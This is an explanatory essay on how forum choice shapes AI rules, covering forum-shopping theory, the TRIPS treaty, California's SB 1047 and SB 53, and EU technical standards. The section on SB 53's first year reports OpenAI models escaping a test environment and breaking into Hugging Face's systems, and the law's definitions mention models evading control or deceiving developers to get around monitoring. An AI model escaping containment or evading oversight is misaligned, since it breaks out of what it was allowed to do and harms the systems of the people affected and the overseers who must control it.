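# How the choice of rulemaking forum shapes which AI risks get governed

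## How a forum can shape the rules it makes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human judgement, such as writing text, screening job applicants or steering a car. Many groups now make rules for it. Parliaments pass laws, engineers agree on technical standards, government departments put conditions on the AI they buy, insurers decide which AI losses they will cover, and trade negotiators settle what one government may demand of another country's software companies. These groups follow different procedures, answer to different people, and have not all addressed the same risks.

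A forum is a body or process, with its own members, procedure and powers, in which people write rules. Forum shopping means taking an issue to the forum most likely to give the result one wants. Forum bias is a forum's systematic tendency to take up some risks or remedies and neglect others, whatever its members intend. Even if every member of a committee worries about a danger, the committee may pass over it because it lacks authority in the matter or because the people who would have pressed the point couldn't afford to attend. If forum bias is large, the choice of forum partly explains why some AI risks have rules and others don't.

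Five kinds of forum help shape AI rules. They differ in who writes the rules and in what someone who breaks them could lose.

- In a legislature, elected members vote on a text that officials and lobbyists have usually worked over beforehand. Someone who breaks the resulting law can face a fine, a court order or, for some offences, prison.
- In a standards body, committees of experts, many of them on company payrolls, write technical documents that describe how to build or test a product. Standards are normally voluntary, so a company that ignores one pays no penalty to the committee. It may lose a certificate, a customer, or the easiest way of showing a regulator that its product is lawful.
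- In procurement, which is government purchasing, officials write conditions into contracts. A supplier that breaks them can lose the contract and sometimes the right to bid for others. A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore them.
- In insurance, insurers and the trade bodies that draft model wordings for them decide what a policy covers. Nobody punishes a customer whose loss falls outside the wording; the customer just pays for it.
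- In trade negotiations, officials from several governments agree a treaty that binds governments and not companies. A government that breaks it may face a complaint from another government and, if it loses and won't change course, tariffs on its exports.

### Four routes from forum to rule

A forum's legal mandate, meaning the subjects over which it has authority, is the most visible way it shapes the rules it makes. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, countries replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses this case in drawing lessons for AI governance from older international bodies. The conflict between ozone and climate policy lasted until governments amended the protocol at Kigali,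 almost thirty years later. It could arise without anyone at the ozone talks being careless about the climate, because a different treaty covered the climate.

A forum also shapes its rules through who takes part. Sometimes a rule decides this, as in trade negotiations, where only governments have a seat. More often it depends on money. *The Choice of Institutional Venues by Interest Groups*, a study of lobbying in the United States, argues that only groups with considerable resources can afford to concentrate on lobbying government agencies rather than Congress, and it expects business groups to do this more than citizens' groups. This prediction is based on costs, not on a count of who lobbies, but it suggests that an agency open to everyone can still hear mostly from business.

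A forum's standards for expertise and evidence can decide whether it recognizes a harm at all. Americans who alleged racial discrimination once had to prove that a particular person had intended it. Later they could rely on statistics showing that a pattern of selection could not have come about by chance, so the same conduct by an employer could pass one test and fail the other. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011), a textbook chapter on policy change, cites this as a shift in measurement that significantly changed the treatment of civil rights.

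A forum's power to impose sanctions can also affect rules made elsewhere. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a procedure for settling disputes between its members, and Cihon and colleagues describe its chilling effect on environmental treaties, whose negotiators have avoided trade measures such as import restrictions for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. They also note that governments sometimes deliberately move an issue to a forum with little power to enforce its rules, because this placates voters without requiring much of the government.

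The routes affect one another. Heavy sanctions make it worth paying to attend, and the people who attend influence what the forum accepts as evidence. So even where a forum does explain a result, it may be hard to tell which of its features caused it.

### Who gets into the fight

Political scientists had the core of this idea long before AI regulation. In his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) observed that a society contains far more potential conflicts than its politics can handle, and that institutions let only a few through. He argued that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict is to provide no arena for it, or no public agency with power to act on it.

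Schattschneider proposed that small changes in a conflict's intensity, visibility, direction or scope can greatly alter how it ends. Scope, the number of people involved, bears most directly on the choice of forum. If Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry joins in, the fight changes whatever Harry does, because a newcomer almost always shifts the balance of forces. Contestants will therefore fight over who gets to take part. The side winning a private dispute has reason to keep it private, and the losing side has reason to appeal to public authority. Schattschneider also argued, against common opinion, that slow and complicated procedures, such as a legislature with two chambers, tend to widen a conflict, because delay gives agitators time to bring more people in. On this view, a quick expert committee is a narrower forum than a slow parliament, even if both publish their drafts.

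Schattschneider compared institutions to the rules of football, which permit some kinds of violence and forbid others. He summed this up in a phrase that political scientists still repeat, "organization is the mobilization of bias". Forum bias applies a version of that claim to risks. Schattschneider told his audience that a point of view like his cannot be proved, so he supplies a mechanism, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

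Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a forum a venue, meaning an institution that can make authoritative decisions, such as a congressional committee, a government department or a court. Venue shopping is the search for a friendlier one. In their account, a small group of officials and interest groups can hold a policy monopoly for decades, as long as one venue keeps control of the issue and one favourable image of it prevails. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for the book that made their theory well known, they planned to use press coverage, congressional records and regulatory data to trace eight American issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety.

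Nuclear power shows the pattern. After the Second World War, enthusiasm for cheap atomic electricity ran high, and the public lost interest once the big decisions were made. The details were left to the Atomic Energy Commission, experts mostly from the private sector, and a few congressional committees. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety in public licensing hearings. Critical articles came to outnumber favourable ones, more congressional committees took an interest, and the small group that had controlled nuclear policy lost its control. Environmental groups had a similar experience. After losing before a federal regulator, they turned to members of Congress who had not been involved. In 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which among other things gave these groups better access to the courts,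 a second friendly forum.

Cairney reports that Baumgartner and Jones describe venue shopping as often a matter of trial and error, and that most issues have no natural venue.

The 1991 plan also contains a finding very close to forum bias in the strict sense. Baumgartner and Jones wrote that American states and cities are generally more receptive to investment policies, while the federal government is more apt to pursue consumption policies. They added that this difference has shifted over time.

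Their theory concerns public bodies, but private bodies write many of the rules that govern products. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), by Büthe and Mattli in The Regulatory Review, summarises a large study of how these private bodies work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) together write 85 percent of international standards for the design or performance of manufactured products. The International Accounting Standards Board writes financial reporting rules that companies follow in more than a hundred countries. Because such bodies have to keep few records, the researchers surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted over two hundred interviews.

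They found that influence depended on whether a country's companies heard early about a coming standard and then presented a common position, not on the country's economic power. Whether companies managed this depended on how they had organised at home. American organisations do this well in finance and badly in product standards, while European ones do the reverse, so American interests tend to prevail in private financial rules and European interests in product rules. On this account, a company can take part in the rulemaking and still lose because it learned of the agenda a year after its rivals did.

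### How patents became trade law

Intellectual property means legal rights, such as patents and copyrights, to stop others from copying an invention or a work. The obvious international forum for it is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, but governments put their strongest common rules in a trade treaty, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS). They adopted it in 1994 at the end of the Uruguay Round, trade negotiations that began in 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

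The UN Conference on Trade and Development, which was set up with poorer countries in mind, tried to take up intellectual property in trade. Developed states resisted, tried to move the issue to WIPO, and later moved it into the trade talks over the protests of developing states. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a leading example of forum shopping.

The mandate of the trade talks was an obstacle. Intellectual property was radically new to GATT, as Macey (2015) notes in *Dispute settlement in TRIPS*, and negotiators disagreed about whether it belonged in talks about goods. Ministers reached consensus on the agenda at Punta del Este, Uruguay, only by leaving the wording ambiguous, and strong disagreement followed over what it covered. The awkward phrase "trade-related" in the treaty's title reflects that problem.

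Moving the negotiations out of WIPO gave developed countries something to bargain with. South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), from a research organisation of developing countries, describes the fear that an enforceable agreement would freeze richer countries' lead in science and technology. Developing countries still gave way, because by refusing they risked losing concessions on agriculture and textiles that their economies badly needed. Rich countries could not have applied this pressure at WIPO, which deals only with intellectual property and has no textile quotas to offer.

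The sanction also changed, because disputes about TRIPS obligations go through the WTO's general dispute settlement procedure. Wolters Kluwer's *TRIPS in Dispute* dates this change from 1 January 1996, when developed countries' one-year transition ended and states could use the procedure to hold one another to account for breaking intellectual property rules. Sell (2010) writes in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* that the obligations required profound and costly changes to domestic institutions. Trade officials ran the talks, so their expertise probably mattered too, but the South Centre's account gives more weight to the bargain.

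After TRIPS was signed in 1994, developing countries and campaign groups that disliked it took intellectual property to bodies dealing with public health, human rights, biodiversity and plant genetic resources, where the membership and mandate suited them better. Legal scholars call this regime shifting, where a regime is the set of principles, rules and procedures that governs an area of international affairs. The campaign led to new treaties in some of these bodies, and to non-binding declarations and new interpretations of existing agreements in others. The weaker side can therefore also choose forums that suit it, but TRIPS is still backed by trade sanctions and a declaration on human rights is not.

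### Forum shopping in AI governance

In 2020, international rules for AI were spread over many bodies with overlapping interests, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether a single central organisation would do better. Forum shopping was one of the considerations they could not settle for or against centralisation. They said it can involve moving an issue from one body to another, abandoning a body, creating a new one, or working in several at once to make them compete.

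Cihon and colleagues' main AI case was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, but progress has been slow. Frustrated campaigners threatened to leave for a new forum, as opponents of landmines had done when they secured the Ottawa Treaty banning the mines. Such a move could break a deadlock, but it could also invite more forum shopping and end in a weak agreement that nobody carries out. When a risk is urgent, the delay alone does damage. For these reasons, Cihon and colleagues hold that forum shopping may help or hurt, and they called for further work to find out which.

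Attendance also differed between forums early on. Leading AI companies sat on the expert group on AI at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, but did not appear to give the same priority to the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Centralising rulemaking would not obviously fix this. A single body is easier for lobbyists to capture because they have only one target, while many scattered bodies favour whoever can afford to send people to all of them.

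They studied international organisations, not government purchasing offices or insurers, but the mechanism should apply there too. An insurer that rewrites a policy, however, is protecting itself from losses rather than deliberately choosing a forum. If choices like that determine which AI risks get rules, then forum bias can operate even where nobody has chosen the forum for its bias.

### Perhaps only power matters

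A simpler explanation may be that strong governments and rich companies get the rules they want wherever the drafting happens, and the forum has little effect of its own. On that view, the interests of the United States and Europe, and poorer countries' dependence on their markets, explain TRIPS, and the change of forum mattered little.

There is considerable evidence that the power and interests of participants may shape rules more than the forum does. South Centre concludes that TRIPS passed more through coercion than through negotiation among equals, and that developed countries essentially dictated its terms. Cihon and colleagues, who take institutional design seriously, grant that the United States led most successful cases of forum-shifting and that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO may only have given American power an institutional form. States with a technological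 lead have broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and a better-designed forum would not obviously change their minds. *The Choice of Institutional Venues by Interest Groups* argues that interest groups care about outcomes, not venues. If so, a concentration of company lobbyists in one forum may show only where companies expect to win, not how the forum affects them.

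Baumgartner and Jones's later chapter, *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, keeps the claim that a venue's rules decide who has standing and who counts as an outsider. But it argues that institutions are effects of policy as well as causes of it, because political fights create, redesign and sometimes destroy them. Explaining a result by its forum therefore requires asking who designed the forum, and the answer may be people who already held power.

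Some outcomes are hard to explain by power alone. Büthe and Mattli find that American companies prevail over accounting rules but lose over rules for machine parts, although they have the same country behind them in both. The nuclear, pesticide and tobacco industries lost ground despite being rich and well connected, and Baumgartner and Jones attribute this partly to changes in jurisdiction. These three cases are weaker evidence because public opinion turned against the industries over the same years. Attention, image and venue reinforced one another, so the cases cannot show what a change of venue would have done alone.

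Developed states spent years getting intellectual property into the trade talks, against resistance and under a doubtful mandate, which would have been a strange use of their time if they could have had the same rules at WIPO. They may have merely chosen the most convenient place to use power they already had. But the trade talks were convenient because they gave access to farm and textile concessions and a working dispute procedure, which are features of the forum. The likeliest reading of TRIPS is that developed states could choose the forum because they were powerful, and that the forum then affected how much they could get with that power.

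Testing whether the same holds for AI requires cases in which one factor stays fixed while another changes. AI rulemaking offers three such comparisons.

The European Union's AI Act leaves the details of one part of its rules to technical standards committees and the details of another to a specially convened drafting process. The same legislators passed both parts in the same period, so their political will cannot explain any difference in which risks the two groups took up. The subject matter could explain it, because the two sets of rules cover different kinds of AI.

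US federal procurement has included AI conditions under two presidents with opposed views on AI policy. If the conditions depended only on who held power, they should change with the president. Features that stay the same, such as the kind of penalty available or the fact that it applies only to suppliers, come from procurement itself.

All five forums have dealt with discrimination by software that employers use to screen job applicants. If legislators, standards committees, purchasing officials, insurers and trade negotiators treat this same harm in recognisably different ways, we can rule out a third explanation, which is that some dangers are easier to write rules about than others. Power is harder to exclude, because employers, software vendors and civil rights groups have more influence in some forums than in others. But their influence depends partly on who takes part in each forum,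 so power could not fully explain the differences without the forum.

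## California's law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. California's legislature has twice passed a bill about the worst damage such models might do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), exactly a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both. Since the bills had the same author and governor, and many of the same companies lobbied on each, the differences between them show fairly clearly how a rule changes on its way through a legislature.

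### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million in computing power. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these models as so advanced that none were yet known to exist. Their analysis quoted an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to disclose the risks they saw.

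The bill was about "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. A developer would have had to:

- build in a way to shut the model down completely before starting to train it, and protect it against theft;
- test the model before release, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable;
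- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The duty of reasonable care had the most legal weight. If a developer broke the rules and someone was hurt, the attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million and then $30 million.

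Myrow (2024), in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, reported the bill's passage for NPR that August. By then the bill had drawn heavy press coverage and lobbying. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several, dropping a proposed new state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed it, which Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls an unusual move on a state bill.

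In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Taken at face value, these objections support a wider law, but the law he signed a year later kept the same computing threshold and dropped most of the duties.

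### The working group

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published its final report in June 2025.

The proposed approach was called "trust but verify". The state lets companies design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the technical knowledge. They must disclose what they do, and public bodies check it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi and a team led by Scott Singer (2026), defends this as a way out of a dilemma. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, the harm may come first. A law that mainly produces evidence is useful in both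 cases.

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that drew on the working group's recommendations in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, suggests that the group's report may have given Wiener the green light to add them. The final act's opening findings also endorse the group's principles.

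The experts therefore supplied the law's main idea, which is disclosure in place of liability, but they weren't responsible for everything it leaves out. They had also recommended outside assessment of companies' safety work, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection turned that into a requirement for yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill reached the governor.

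### What SB 53 requires

The central definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is that of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

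- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property. The words "a single incident" exclude much more, since a million small frauds would not qualify however much they cost in total.

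A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk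 from models it uses internally.

All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. They also may not retaliate against employees who handle these risks and report a specific and substantial danger. The penalties in the chapter on frontier developers apply only to large ones. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test.

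| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations |
| Before release | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty; company describes its use of outside assessors |
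| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The idea of reasonable care appears in SB 53's findings, where legislators wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but nobody can sue to enforce a finding.

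A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the attorney general can penalise it for failing to do so, which makes a voluntary policy enforceable. But the company writes the framework, and a cautious legal department will prefer a vague framework to a precise one. The company may also change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

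### The last week of amendments

The public can follow a California bill in detail. Committee staff publish an analysis before each hearing that lists the organisations for and against the bill. Anyone can compare versions of the text, and CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, runs a site that tracks each bill's progress. At Assembly hearings, a couple of main witnesses usually speak for each side, and everyone else may give their name, organisation and position.

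The California Legislature's floor analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53, meaning the groups that asked Wiener to carry it. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final votes, and OpenAI opposed it.

Another staff analysis for the California Legislature lists what changed late in the process. Legislators:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
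- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- made assessments of internally used models confidential, when companies would previously have had to publish them;
- displaced local rules on the same subject.

Legislators amended the bill on September 5, 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) took up the new text on September 11, and the Senate gave its final approval on September 13 by a vote of 29–8, according to LegiScan's record of the bill's votes, *CA SB53*. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, but that was before Wiener added the transparency rules, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that senators agreed about regulating frontier developers.

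Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The timing of the changes is consistent with this, and companies would have welcomed nearly all of them, but the amendments don't identify who requested them. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the narrow definition of who qualifies for the new protections. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves unchanged, but that law mainly covers reports of legal violations, and a dangerous model may not break any law.

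Lobbying disclosures are less helpful than the bill's text because they don't show how much a company spent lobbying on SB 53. Organisations that employ lobbyists in Sacramento must report every quarter how much they spent in total and which bills they lobbied on, but they needn't divide the total between bills.

The legislature has a mixed record here on openness, which is supposed to be its great strength as a forum. Anyone can find out that the penalty fell by nine-tenths, but it's much harder to find out who persuaded legislators to cut it. Few members of the public could have read the new text and organised a response within eight days. Schattschneider expected slow, two-chamber procedures to draw more people into a conflict, which seems right for most of SB 53's nine months but wrong for its last week.

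### A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations

Legislators use computing power as a threshold because it is one of the few things a developer knows before training a model. Nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do until afterwards, but the developer has to buy the computing time beforehand. An outsider can also check the figure, at least roughly, from the size of the data centre and the length of the training run. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them and whether others can verify it.

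The weakness is that better training methods let a company build an equally capable model with less computing. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a score, has become a large part of training, so a figure that left it out would be a poor guide to whether a model meets the legal threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish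 clarified that Kaplan's figure includes training after the first stage. If so, most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models under California law.

Some cases are open to dispute. Companies often build one version of a model on top of another, and SB 53 requires the developer to add up the computing operations used at each stage. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted this way. The act also does not address computing that a company uses on a larger model whose outputs help train a smaller one.

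Anthropic itself almost certainly remains covered. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, reads Kaplan's statement as consistent with the company's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. Its revenue is far above $500 million. So the law reaches the company but not most of its models, and the duties divide accordingly:

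- The framework, the release reports and the summaries on internal use apply only to frontier models.
- Companies must report critical safety incidents involving frontier models. For other models the act merely encourages them to report.
- The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to foundation models in general. An employee on the safety team could therefore report a grave danger from a smaller Claude model and have legal protection, although the company had no duty to publish anything about that danger.

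Legislators passed SB 53 because they found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent, even though leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic can still choose to publish safety reports on its smaller models.

The gap is likely to widen. Nesov, a commenter, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3×10^26 operations to train, and that training has since become about three times as efficient. If so, a company could now match it with about 10^26 operations, but the law defines a frontier model as one that used more than that. Both guesses could be well off, but it is hard to dispute that training is becoming more efficient, and a company could end up below the threshold without trying to evade the law.

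Legislators wrote in the findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. They also told the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but changing the computing threshold takes another act. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have reset the threshold itself from 2027, so the vetoed bill was more adaptable on the point that Newsom criticised.

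Replacing the measure is not easy either. Kaplan's article mostly discusses another candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their progress. Loss tracks ability more closely than computing does, but it misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning, a stage whose computing SB 53 counts. A legislature could instead apply duties to every highly capable model from a large developer, but it would then have to define "highly capable".

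### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Pho reports that the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold, although it looked like the kind of event the law was meant to address.

That answer is unsurprising given how the law defines a critical safety incident. Theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape that injures nobody can fall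 outside all four. Under SB 1047, an incident would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would have had a better chance of counting. Wiener told Pho that the state should have kept to the original draft.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed, Constantin (2026) reported on August 24 in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. That left a week to pass a bill, because the legislature can pass almost none after August 31 in even-numbered years. On September 18 Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. In November, two years after he vetoed binding safety duties, his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight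 in a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

Outsiders have had little information by which to judge the law in its first year, because incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblower reports are all exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries, but only from January 1, 2027. California's constitution required legislators to justify these exemptions in the act, and they argued that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

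New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's, and set up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

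In both states, a majority of elected legislators voted for duties to prevent harm, but the governor would sign only if those duties were removed. Legislatures therefore seem able to impose strict rules on frontier developers. The bills were narrowed at the stage where opponents had to persuade only one official. Powerful companies would have sought the same result in any forum, but the need for a governor's signature gave them an especially good opportunity to get it.

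### The case for and against a legislature

The best argument for a legislature is that its rules bind companies that never agreed to them. The attorney general can sue OpenAI or Google under SB 53. A legislature can also take up almost any subject. Colorado's passed a law about discrimination by AI systems and California's passed one about mass deaths, so the kind of forum doesn't determine which risk gets attention. Wiener's interest and the sponsors' priorities probably explain California's choice better. Because bill drafts are public, critics can point to the exact provision that was removed and ask for it to be restored, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in.

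Legislation is slow. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the first official figures on incidents are due in 2027. In between, AI companies went through several generations of models, and the compute used to train many frontier models fell below the statute's threshold. Lobbying is another problem, though not one limited to legislatures, and companies also have an advantage that doesn't depend on money. Few people understand frontier models well enough to write rules for them, and those people change employers. Among those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, Cuéllar has since gone to Anthropic, another author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but legislators who want independent advice have few people to ask.

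SB 53 has effects beyond California. Anyone can read a framework published on a company's website, and Ziosi and coauthors credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. MultiState (2025) suggested that aligned laws in two large states could be harder for the federal government to override. But a state legislature also has to accommodate federal power. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so federal officials buying AI can, within limits, set aside the state's rules.

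In early December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the local outlet Focal News, the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may devote to AI that improves itself, and require independent checks of monthly safety reports. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, so the legislature would not fix the numbers this time.

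## European technical standards for high-risk AI

The European Union's legislators left most of the detail of their AI law to engineers, whereas California's wrote the details of theirs themselves, down to the number of arithmetic operations. Much of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, deals with high-risk AI systems. These are systems used in a listed sensitive area, such as education, hiring or policing, or as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, to learn from suitable data and to allow human oversight, but technical standards are supposed to define how accurate the system must be and which data are suitable.

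Since 1985, EU legislators have set only "essential requirements" in product law and left private standards bodies to work out the details for products such as toys, machines and medical devices. The AI Act extends this method to software that can violate people's rights without physically injuring anyone.

### From the Commission's request to legal force

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

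1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three standards bodies that EU law recognises. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.
2. Experts write a draft. CEN and CENELEC do this through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021 and divided into working groups.
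3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and against its own request.
6. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the gazette in which the EU publishes its laws.

Citation brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that if a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) follows the standard, authorities must assume it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A provider may prove compliance some other way, but it would have to work out for itself what the Act requires and then defend that reading, so most will follow the standard.

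For biometric systems such as face recognition, the standards also affect who checks the system. A provider may assess its own system if it follows cited standards, but must use an outside certifier if there are no standards to follow. Providers in the other listed areas assess their own systems either way.

The Commission can accept or refuse a standard but may not rewrite its technical content. It could issue its own "common specifications" if a standard is bad or missing, though it said in its February reply that it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards were unsatisfactory. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

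The Commission left out the third recognised standards body, the telecommunications institute ETSI. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites a report that EU officials thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. If so, the Commission chose between forums partly based on who participated in them.

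The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and an amended one in June 2025. The request covers these articles:

- Article 9, on managing risks throughout a system's life;
- Article 10, on training and test data;
- Article 11, on technical documentation;
- Article 12, on automatic record-keeping;
- Article 13, on information for the organisations that use the system;
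- Article 14, on human oversight;
- Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- Article 17, on the provider's quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what it sells;
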